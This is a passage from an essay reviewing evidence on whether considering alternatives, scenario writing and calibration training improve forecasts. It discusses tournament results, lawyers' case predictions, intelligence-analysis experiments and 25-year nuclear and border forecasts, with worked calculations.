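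Either choice depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose someone adds a flood that would destroy either terminal at a loss of $1 billion. The plan with the least regret is now to build nothing, whether the chance of a flood is one in five or one in a million. To leave the flood out, the planners have to judge that its probability is too low to matter.

Wright and Goodwin concede that no organisation can prepare for every scenario, and that writers on crisis management have not worked out how much preparation is worth its cost. They correctly point out that any one detailed story has an infinitesimal chance of coming true. But a planner can still give a probability to the broad future the story illustrates, such as growing trade and an expanding rival, preferably before writing the story.

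Planners have a stronger argument when they warn against false precision. Managers who hear that an event has a 3% chance may stop thinking about it, even if the figure is little better than a guess. But the port doesn't need an exact figure to choose a terminal. If the last three futures are equally likely, the large terminal is the better choice whenever the probability of the first is above about 31%. Planners who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above 31%, and if they can't, the small terminal's flexibility is worth more to them.

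### Attaching short-term questions to scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenarios with scored forecasts. It discusses a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. These futures range from dominance to collapse, so a government can't tell which to prepare for. Forecasters can't simply supply the probability of each, because even the best do little better than chance on political events three to five years away.

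Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, each precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. For the scenario in which China triumphs, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Skilled forecasters give probabilities and revise them as news arrives. If the forecasts across a cluster all move towards one scenario, the government reconsiders its strategy, possibly before any of the events happens.

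Pairing scenarios with question clusters would give people who work on distant futures some of the feedback they lack. It should also make it harder for scenario writers to see signs of their scenarios everywhere, because they have to specify the signs in advance. Scoblic and Tetlock support the proposal with reasoning and examples but do not report an experiment. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and training, promotes the article alongside its own monitoring tool, but this doesn't test the proposal either. A trial could give some analysts scenarios with question clusters and others scenarios alone, then compare how well each group forecasts events five years away.

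However, scoring the short-term questions does not show whether the answers are good evidence about 2050. Suppose analysts give the triumphant China scenario a 25% chance. They think growth above 10% in 2023 has a 4% chance if China is on that path and a 2% chance if it isn't. Growth that fast would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, raising the probability to 40%. Slower growth, which is far more likely either way, would lower it only to about 24.6%. The analysts would probably learn almost nothing from the question, and they couldn't check their 4% and 2% estimates until 2050, if then. Forecasters could be perfectly calibrated on economic growth while everyone misjudged what it implied for China's place in the world.

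Combining several answers is also difficult. Three results that each double the odds would raise the probability from 25% to 73% if they were independent. If all three reflected the same economic boom, the right figure would be much closer to 40%. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a diverse set of questions, which should reduce double counting, but analysts would still have to judge how much the answers overlap.

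## What happens when forecasts of real events are scored

Researchers can use short-term questions to test whether considering alternatives improves forecasts of real events, though the results may reveal little about forecasts for China in 2050. Supporters of arguing the opposite expect the gain that Koriat and colleagues found on general-knowledge questions to extend to forecasts, because forecasters are similarly overconfident. In *Subjective Confidence in Forecasts* (1982), Baruch Fischhoff and Don MacGregor found that people's confidence in forecasts matched their accuracy about as poorly as it does on general-knowledge questions. Sceptics can answer that overconfidence in forecasts may still need a different remedy.

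### Training forecasters for a tournament

The largest test took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Starting in September 2011, five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own volunteers. Mellers and colleagues report the results from the first two years.

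In the first year, 1,593 people gave probabilities on the project's website. The researchers randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also had some people work alone, some work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some work in teams. Each training course took about 45 minutes, and people could go back to it during the year.

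One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's prime minister, would leave office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. The researchers averaged each person's error over the days a question was open, so a bad forecast worsened a person's score more the longer they left it unchanged. Eighty-five questions closed in the first year. Over both years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 days to more than a year.

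Scenario training made people more accurate than no training did (t = 3.25), and probability training made them more accurate than scenario training did (t = 2.23, p = .026). The table shows average Brier scores at different stages of the questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each cell lists the scores for no training, scenario training and probability training, in that order. On the tournament's scale, someone who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

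| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44, 0.41, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.29 |
| Working alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.39, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.23 |
| Working in teams | 0.42, 0.36, 0.35 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.22, 0.24, 0.19 |

Among people working alone, scenario training reduced the first-week error by about 7% and probability training by about 9%. These gains are modest but impressive for a 45-minute course.

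The benefit of scenario training seems to have faded as questions went on. In the middle two weeks, people with scenario training scored at most 0.01 better than untrained people, and in the last week the teams with scenario training did slightly worse than the untrained teams. Probability training kept more of its advantage. Mellers and colleagues didn't test this pattern, so it could be partly noise. But it would make sense if thinking through possible futures helps most before news has ruled most of them out.

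The results for calibration are weaker than those for accuracy. Calibration differed significantly across the three training groups (p = .04), but Mellers and colleagues don't report a separate comparison between scenario training and no training. All three groups were overconfident, the untrained group most of all. The evidence that training affected resolution is much stronger (p < .001), although this test also compares all three groups at once. A gain in resolution suggests that training did more than make people cautious.

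Some of the remaining overconfidence had little to do with neglected alternatives. People who said 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters not updating their forecasts. A forecaster who carefully lists objections in September but never returns to the question will still be relying on September's news in December.

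A single question could have given the wrong impression that the training made forecasts worse. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best of them started near 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in past four-month periods, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Higher scores are worse, and trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, equivalent to forecasting 15% throughout, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31.

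### What else the scenario course taught

The scenario course taught much more than how to consider alternatives. It covered decision trees and warned people against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the course also had people question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases before giving a 95% range.

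Two of these warnings address the errors that Tetlock's experts made when they imagined the futures of Canada and Japan. The warnings may have limited such errors enough for scenario writing to help, or they may have produced most of the benefit on their own.

Suppose 20 questions ask whether something will change by a certain date, and it does in four cases. A forecaster who gives each change a 35% chance scores 0.365 on the tournament's scale. If a warning against predicting too much change leads her to say 25% every time, she scores 0.325, which is 11% better, though she has considered no new alternatives. Chang and colleagues also reported an 11% gain from scenario training in the first year. But the warning doesn't improve her resolution, so if scenario training contributed to the rise in resolution, it must have done more than discourage predictions of change.

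Comparing the two courses doesn't isolate the effect of considering alternatives either. The probability course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened and to average estimates from models, polls and experts. It also warned them about overconfidence and confirmation bias, so both groups had some reason to look for evidence against their first impression.

Chang and colleagues also found a smaller difference between the courses than Mellers and colleagues did. They analysed 384 people who had forecast on more than 30 questions in the first year. The average score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either course. With so few people, Chang and colleagues could easily have missed a small advantage for probability training. Leaving out people who answered fewer questions may also have distorted the comparison, because both courses led people to attempt fewer questions.

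The project never repeated its test of scenario training alone. According to Chang and colleagues, it merged the two courses in the second year, then expanded the combined course in the third. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. This is good evidence that a short course can improve forecasts of world events, but the results can't show how much of the improvement came from considering alternatives. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the training to win the tournament rather than to test each principle separately.

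Part of the gain may have come from more frequent updating. In the first year, trained people made 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained people made 1.35. People who updated more were more accurate. Chang and colleagues estimate that updating accounted for a small part of the effect of training. Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often people updated and when they first forecast, and found that both courses still helped.

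In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained with comparison classes (base rates from similar cases) had an average score of 0.17, where lower is better. The average was 0.37 for forecasts with no principle ticked, 0.40 for those explained with unlikely "wildcard" events, and 0.63 for those explained with other perspectives. When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together, comparison classes were associated with better forecasts and other perspectives with worse ones, while wildcards had no significant association with accuracy.

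People chose which principle to cite, so these scores are only weak evidence that forecasters should use base rates and stop looking for other points of view. Forecasters probably cited comparison classes on questions where good comparisons existed, and they may have looked for other perspectives when a question was hard or their first idea didn't seem to work. Post-mortems had the worst average score, 1.04, most likely because people tend to write them after a forecast has gone wrong.

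A better test would randomly assign people to three groups, each taking part of the scenario course. All three could receive the warnings about change and about probabilities that total more than 100%. The first group would receive only those warnings, the second would also write rival scenarios, and the third would instead spend the same time writing general notes on each question. If the second group did best, researchers could attribute its advantage to the scenarios. They could run the same comparison on language models at little cost, using events after the end of a model's training data, but people might respond to the instructions differently.

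### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

An experiment with lawyers comes much closer to isolating the effect of arguing the opposite. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers to each choose a case they expected to go to trial in 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer described the least that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers had estimated a 64.3% chance of success on average, but they met their goals only 56.8% of the time.

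The researchers randomly assigned some lawyers to list reasons they might miss their goal and then give a probability. The 212 lawyers who did this were 64.3% confident on average, the same as the 269 who listed reasons afterwards or not at all. In both groups, lawyers who gave probabilities above 60% were clearly overconfident.

The groups did differ among lawyers with low expectations. In the whole sample, lawyers who gave probabilities of 45% or less averaged 27% but met their goals 48% of the time. This underconfidence was significant only among those who hadn't listed reasons first. But thinking about failure should have made these lawyers even more pessimistic, and the groups had only 27 and 38 lawyers, so the difference is more likely due to chance.

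The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Given how much the lawyers' answers varied, listing reasons could have lowered average confidence by up to about 4 points without the researchers detecting it. The margin of error for the difference in overconfidence is wider, roughly 9 points either way, because each lawyer contributed only one win or loss. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, writing one contrary reason reduced overconfidence by 2.2 points, which would have been too small for this experiment to detect.

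Even so, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had good reason to expect a larger effect, since the lawyers knew a great deal about what they were forecasting. Perhaps they knew too much for the exercise to help. Anyone preparing for trial has to consider the other side's arguments, so a lawyer who writes down "weak witness" has probably already allowed for it. The reasons lawyers gave most often concerned the facts of the case and the unpredictability of judges and juries. Only about 3% of those who gave reasons listed the skill or preparation of either side's lawyer first, which suggests that few were questioning their own performance.

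Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suspect that the lawyers started from the result they wanted and adjusted too little for uncertainty. Lawyers also have some control over the outcome and a duty to fight for their clients, so they may overestimate how much their own efforts can overcome a problem. Similarly, the students in Newby-Clark and colleagues' research described how their assignments could go wrong and then ignored those possibilities. In earlier experiments with simulated cases, people became less biased after thinking about their own side's weaknesses. They had no real client or reputation at stake, which may have made those weaknesses easier to accept.

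Long experience didn't improve the lawyers' calibration. Those with more than ten years in practice were about as confident as less experienced lawyers and met their goals about as often. One reason may be that they misremembered their original goals. When the researchers asked about the outcome without reminding the lawyers of their goals, 66% claimed to have achieved them, but only 57% had. Of the 208 who fell short, two thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the result.

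Lawyers' average forecast was 64%, close to the 66% success rate they reported, so a lawyer who relied on memory would think her forecasts were fine. Only the written goals showed that the lawyers had been overconfident. A forecaster who doesn't write down in advance what would count as success can know how an event turned out and still learn nothing from it.

### Predictions inside scenarios

Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019) took their forecasts from the scenarios themselves in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*. In early December 2015, they taught 40 Turkish university students a brainstorming technique and asked them to imagine that Turkey had banned all Syrian refugees from entering. Each student wrote three to six scenarios about what might follow within six months. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could compare the scenarios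 with events.

The students' first scenarios contained up to 17 forecasts each, although nobody had asked for any. People may therefore make predictions when they write scenarios, even though some planners insist that scenarios aren't predictions. On average, 45% of the students' forecasts came true, and students who made more forecasts were no less accurate.

It is hard to say whether 45% is good, because the share of forecasts that came true depends as much on how bold the students were as on how well they understood the crisis. One student's prediction that the ban "might affect unemployment rate" would be hard to get wrong, whereas a forecast that a particular government would intervene could easily fail. Wicke and colleagues also counted a forecast as wrong if they found no reliable report that it had come true, so the real figure may be somewhat higher.

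The students gave no probabilities, so the researchers couldn't measure calibration. The experiment also had no group that made forecasts without writing scenarios. Brainstorming is a quick way to produce forecasts, as Wicke and colleagues say, but their experiment doesn't show that it improves the forecasts. They acknowledge that brainstorming may make unlikely outcomes seem too likely.

### Comparing rival hypotheses

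Intelligence agencies teach a more structured way of considering alternatives, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish them, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Much like writing down contrary reasons, this is meant to stop her from collecting support for her first idea.

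In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation worked on a problem with a known solution. The researchers randomly chose half of them to learn analysis of competing hypotheses in a half-day session and then use it. Everyone read about a man from an invented region with four tribes and judged which tribe he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe.

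The table shows why this was difficult. The last column gives the correct probabilities from Bayes's rule, treating the 12 facts as independent. The middle column, calculated from the other two, shows approximately what an analyst would conclude if she ignored the size of the tribes.

| Tribe | Share of population | From the 12 facts alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 35% | 8% |
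| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The population figures favor Dengo, and the facts about the man don't distinguish Acanda from Conda. An analyst needs both to see that Conda is the best answer. The technique has no step for base rates, and only 3 of the 25 analysts who used it considered the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. The two groups chose Conda at about the same rate, 36% with the technique and 33% without it.

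In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the probabilities that the analysts gave in the same experiment. Analysts who used the technique gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities than those who didn't. Nearly everyone in both groups considered every hypothesis, but they had trouble turning the evidence into probabilities, and the grid was little help with that.

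Supporters could object that few analysts used the technique properly. Only five of the 25 followed the instruction to choose a hypothesis by counting the evidence against it, and most added up the evidence on both sides. Nine of the 25 gave a final answer that didn't match their own grid. So the experiment tests what analysts do after half a day of training, which is what an agency needs to know, but it doesn't test the technique used as its designer intended. Counting only the evidence against each hypothesis might not have helped, since that method doesn't account for the tribes' sizes.

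A more serious limitation is that the problem uses exact figures. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of the technique used numerical evidence that people could assume was perfectly accurate. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. However, an analyst with exact percentages can calculate the answer without the grid. The grid might be more useful when there is nothing to calculate, such as when comparing satellite photographs with an informant's rumours.

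There is some evidence that the technique can reduce confirmation bias. In a 2008 experiment with only 24 participants, described by Dhami and colleagues, it did so among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, but not among those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. Even if the result is right, it concerns how people weigh new evidence, and someone who weighs evidence fairly can still give poor probabilities if they start from the wrong base rate.

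### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Time until the outcome | Feedback | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues | Probabilities for world events | 102 days on average | Brier scores during the tournament | Brier score, calibration and resolution |
| Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues | Probability of success in one's own case | Expected trial in 6 to 12 months | None before the forecast | Calibration |
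| Wicke and colleagues | Scenarios following a refugee ban | Up to 6 months | None before the forecasts | Share of forecasts that came true |
| Dhami and colleagues | Identifying a man's tribe | Already settled | None before the answer | Choice of the most probable tribe |

Only the tournament and the lawyers' experiment compared probabilities with later events. Training that included scenarios made the tournament's volunteers more accurate, while listing reasons for failure had no detectable benefit for the lawyers. But the volunteers took a whole course and the lawyers did one short exercise, so some part of the course other than considering alternatives could explain the difference.

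The lawyers' personal stake could also explain the difference. The volunteers had no control over whether Berlusconi resigned, and the project paid them the same however accurate they were. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend that lawyers ask an outsider to assess their chances, which suggests a way to test this explanation. Lawyers not involved in the cases could read the same files, list the reasons each case might fail and give their own probabilities. If listing reasons improved their calibration but not that of the lawyers running the cases, the personal stake would be a reasonable explanation.

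Feedback alone can't explain why training helped in the tournament, because untrained volunteers also saw their scores. But feedback may have helped trained volunteers apply what they had learned. Volunteers answered 48 questions on average in the first year, so someone who imagined too many dramatic futures in October could see by Christmas that this had hurt her scores and change her approach. The lawyers each made one forecast and waited months for the result, and some then wrongly believed that the result had met their original goal.

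## What changes when outcomes are slow or rare

Today, a forecaster can list objections to her view of an event in 2050. She may lower her probability in response, but she can't determine from the objections alone how far to lower it. The tournament's volunteers could learn how much to adjust from their scores within months. Someone whose forecasts take decades to resolve has to guess, and a bad guess can leave her worse calibrated than before.

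### How far to lower a probability

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 90% probability to her favoured answer on each of many questions, then lowers it to 80% after arguing the opposite. Her squared calibration error is the square of the gap between her stated probability and the share of answers she gets right. Lowering the probability reduces this error from (0.90 − 0.75)², or 0.0225, to 0.0025 if she is right 75% of the time, but raises it from 0.0025 to 0.0225 if she is right 95% of the time.

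| Share of answers right | Error at 90% | Error at 85% | Error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 85% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |

If she moves from p to a lower probability q, and f is the share she gets right, her error falls by

$$(p-f)^2-(q-f)^2=(p-q)(p+q-2f)$$

This is positive only when f is below the midpoint of p and q, which here is 85%. If she thinks her true accuracy is equally likely to be 75% or 95%, lowering her confidence to 80% gains her nothing on average, and she does best by lowering it only to 85%.

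Someone who recommends arguing the opposite could reply that good counterarguments should lower a forecaster's confidence more when she is wrong, rather than by ten points every time. Suppose she starts at 90% on every question, and the exercise lowers her confidence to 85% when she is right and 65% when she is wrong. Her Brier score then improves from 0.21 to 0.12 if she is right 75% of the time, and from 0.05 to 0.04 if she is right 95% of the time. An exercise that worked like this would help even an underconfident forecaster, and she could use it safely without feedback.

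The evidence for this mechanism is weak, because in Koriat and colleagues' grid experiment, people's confidence did not depend on how strong their first objection was.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether someone is too confident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 500 questions with two possible answers, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, or whether Magna Carta came before the birth of Mohammed. They split the questions into an easy half and a hard half, assuming that a question is harder when the numbers being compared, such as populations or dates, are closer together. Earlier researchers had often called a question hard because participants got it wrong, which exaggerates the effect of difficulty on calibration.

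The 35 people in the analysis got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. Of the 12 with no calibration training, 10 were underconfident on the easy half, but the group as a whole was overconfident on the hard half. Their confidence fell only about 37% as much as their accuracy on the hard questions. If accuracy falls by 20 points and confidence by 7, someone well calibrated on the easy questions will be overconfident by 13 points on the hard ones.

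Lichtenstein and Fischhoff explain this as a regression effect. People have only a rough sense of how difficult a question is, so their confidence varies less with difficulty than their accuracy does. Even when people said 50% on an easy question, meaning they were guessing, they were right about 60% of the time. To correct for difficulty, people would have to notice that they feel fairly sure, judge separately that the question is hard, and then lower their confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took the test themselves and adjusted for difficulty better than most, but they couldn't say how they did it.

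Questions about the distant future are usually hard, which is a reason to expect overconfidence. But some are easy, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon within 25 years. A forecaster who raises that probability from 1% to 10% to guard against overconfidence has probably made her forecast worse.

### Correcting too far

Eight of the 35 people, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were researchers and assistants who had read the literature on overconfidence. All eight were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average, whereas the untrained people were overconfident by 5.7 points. The experts had apparently tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The calibration term was .0100 for the experts and .0118 for the untrained people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

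Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and nobody had measured their calibration before they read the research. The test was also easier for them, since they got 75% of the questions right, compared with 68% for the untrained group. But six of them were slightly underconfident even on the harder half of the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also had earlier results from 19 employees of a research institute, including similar psychologists, who knew nothing about calibration and were severely overconfident.

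A study of professionals found similar overcorrection. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course teaches a routine for every estimate. Analysts make an initial estimate, compare a bet on it with a game of chance at the same odds, assume they are wrong and give plausible reasons why, and then make any adjustment their earlier test results suggest.

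The analysts answered questions about city populations. When they gave 90% ranges, they were overconfident before the course and better calibrated after it. On true-or-false questions, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Those who improved most on one task were not especially likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at telling when they were right.

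The study had no untrained comparison group and can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of the rest of the routine. It is still a useful warning because the analysts overcorrected despite receiving feedback throughout the course. Kelly and Mandel also cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts that were underconfident on average. Underconfident analysts need encouragement to give more extreme probabilities, and a habit of arguing the opposite could make their reports even less informative.

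Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, suggest one reason why people overcorrect. Few people normally write down reasons against their own answers, so some may take being asked to do so as a hint that they should be less confident. To avoid giving such a hint, the researchers had 175 people sort 50 questions into three to six piles by how sure they felt, then give each pile a probability.

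The sorting made almost no difference. All the groups were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, about as much as people who had answered the same questions in the ordinary way. When people said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time. One neutral method failed, but that doesn't prove that contrary reasons work only as a hint to be less confident. If they do, someone who learns to be less confident on hard questions may, as Fischhoff and colleagues warn, become badly underconfident on the next easy task.

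### What people learn from quiz questions

Most advice about calibration comes from quizzes, where a researcher can give people hundreds of correct answers in an afternoon. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training study, nearly all the improvement came right after the first of 11 sessions. Koriat and colleagues infer from this that people had learned a simple adjustment to the numbers they wrote down. Someone who finds that she is right 75% of the time when she says 90% can start writing 75% without thinking any differently about the questions.

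A second training experiment, with only three sessions, produced the same pattern. About a third of the people in the two experiments already seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training. A blanket instruction to be less confident would probably have made them worse at it.

An adjustment of this kind suits the questions people trained on. The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks, and Koriat and colleagues report that it did not extend to questions with the same answer format but different content. Fifteen of the trained people took the 500-question test between three months and a year after training. Their calibration term was .0055, about half that of the other groups, so the benefit seemed to have lasted.

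But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspect that the test's difficulty happened to suit the trained group. Comparing the easy and hard halves, they estimated that trained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 63% right. For untrained people, the estimate was about 78%. The trained group had got 67% right in their last training session and did about as well on this test. On an easier test, they might therefore have been worse calibrated than untrained people.

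A forecaster who practises on quizzes may learn useful habits, such as saying 50% when she is guessing and hesitating to say 100%. But she may not learn how many percentage points to subtract from her confidence in a forecast about 2050. To learn that, she would need to know how often she is right on questions of similar difficulty.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a forecaster says 90% and is right only 75% of the time. To discover this from her record, she needs enough outcomes to tell overconfidence from bad luck. The usual standard is a test that wrongly finds fault with a well-calibrated forecaster 5% of the time and detects a real gap of this size 80% of the time. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of independent outcomes is approximately

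$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+0.84\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}}{0.90-0.75}\right)^2\approx 40$$

The square roots measure how much a single outcome varies if she is right 90% or 75% of the time. If she makes four such forecasts a year, each about an event ten years away, she will wait about 20 years for her fortieth outcome. If she is right 85% of the time instead of 75%, the gap is only 5 points and she needs about 316 outcomes.

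Testing whether an exercise reduces overconfidence takes many more. Take the fall from 9.1 points to 2.8 in Koriat and colleagues' grid experiment, and suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall of that size between two separate groups. Overconfidence is the average difference between stated probability and outcome, and the Brier score is the average of the squares of those differences, so the variance is the Brier score minus the square of overconfidence:

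$$0.246-0.091^2\approx0.238\qquad 0.209-0.028^2\approx0.208$$

The number of forecasts for each group is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(0.238+0.208)}{(0.091-0.028)^2}\approx 880$$

In each condition, 680 answers were enough for Koriat and colleagues, partly because they compared the same people with and without the exercise. Writing a single contrary reason reduced overconfidence by only 2.2 points. If variances were similar, a researcher would need more than 7,000 forecasts in each group to detect that reduction.

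These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but world events often share causes. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and Pakistan followed, so someone who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the other. If forecasts come in clusters of m, and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With clusters of four and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the forecaster who needed 40 outcomes now needs about 100. In the extreme case, where all 40 of her forecasts depend on whether one treaty survives, she will be either right or wrong about all of them, and we couldn't learn much about her calibration from either result.

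Outcomes matter less if a researcher only wants to know whether an exercise changes people's forecasts. She can randomly assign people to do the exercise or not, ask both groups for probabilities of the same events, and compare the averages the same day. This may be why so many experiments on considering alternatives only compare forecasts.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A few researchers have waited for slow outcomes to resolve. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, with a verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether countries' borders would change through secession,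 force or negotiation.

The researchers chose slow, rare events to give forecasters a fair chance. They left out countries like Iceland, which would have been too easy. After 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions on the final lists had ended in a change. In 1997, people counted as experts on a topic if they had written articles or other analysis about it. Eleven of the 34 qualified as experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

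The table shows Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1. The base-rate rows show how someone would have scored by using the actual frequency of change over the period as the probability for every case. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, experts | .02 | .03 | .05 |
| Nuclear status, non-experts | .03 | .06 | .08 |
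| Nuclear status, base rate | .02 | .09 | .10 |
| Borders, experts | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Borders, non-experts | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Borders, base rate | .09 | .11 | .17 |

Everyone became less accurate at longer horizons, but the forecasts were still informative after 25 years. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within that time and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders. Averaging several people's forecasts, which requires no feedback, improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

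Calibration can look excellent when events are rare. Most of the events in these forecasts didn't happen, and 65% of all the forecasts were 0%. Someone who had said 0% for every country on the nuclear list would have had a calibration term below .01. Across all three horizons, the actual term on nuclear questions was .002 for experts and .003 for non-experts, and on borders it was .002 for both. The experts' advantage came mainly from resolution, which was .046, twice the non-experts' .023.

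The nuclear results also rest on much less evidence than the almost 2,800 forecasts suggest, because there were only three real changes, in India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts with non-experts across 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and horizon, and reported a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. That comparison treats the combinations as separate evidence, although Pakistan's nuclear tests alone determined the outcomes of five of them. The experts' advantage may well be real, but three events in one period of history are limited evidence for it.

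The errors also differed between topics. On average, the 25-year forecasts were 6 points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for borders. A forecaster who had learned from border disputes to give more weight to change would have made her nuclear weapons forecasts worse by applying the same correction to them.

Even 25 years provides very little feedback on the rarest events. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. There was no such attack, so the experts scored better. A single attack by 2007 would have reversed that ranking. The absence of an attack also doesn't show that the risk was low. If the risk had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack, and the chance of no attack would fall below 5% only after 59 years.

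Tetlock and colleagues did not ask anyone to consider alternatives, so their study can't show whether doing so helps. Their forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The study is evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead. It also suggests that expertise matters, at least for nuclear weapons. One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, with South Asia and North Korea as the likely exceptions. This forecaster started from the general tendency and then looked for cases that might break it.

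The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the lawyers expected their trials within a year, so neither experiment shows what considering alternatives does to forecasts over two years or more. Kuhn and Sniezek gave students scenarios and asked them for forecasts over fifty years. If those forecasts survive, someone could now score the parts that cover the first thirty years. A new trial could use Tetlock's questions, randomly assign half the forecasters to write rival scenarios, and publish the first results after five years.

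### Substitutes for feedback

Forecasters who can't wait that long can try to get feedback by scoring short-term questions linked to the distant event, as Scoblic and Tetlock propose. Even an answer that barely changes the probability of the distant event can show whose reasoning is going wrong. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb, while the other reverses those two probabilities.

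North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both forecasts would have received the same poor score, even though the first was badly wrong about the regime and the second about its weapons. Asking whether the regime would last until 2000 would have begun to reveal this difference early, and comparing the reasons behind the forecasts might have corrected both.

A good short-term record may also identify people whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. The nuclear experts were ahead after both 5 and 25 years, while the border forecasts showed no gap at either point. But these comparisons overlap, because a country that tested a bomb in the first 5 years was also counted as a change at 10 and 25 years. A stronger test would be whether accuracy in the first 5 years predicted accuracy on countries whose status changed later.

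Forecasters can also check whether their probabilities fit together. If an event has the same chance f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

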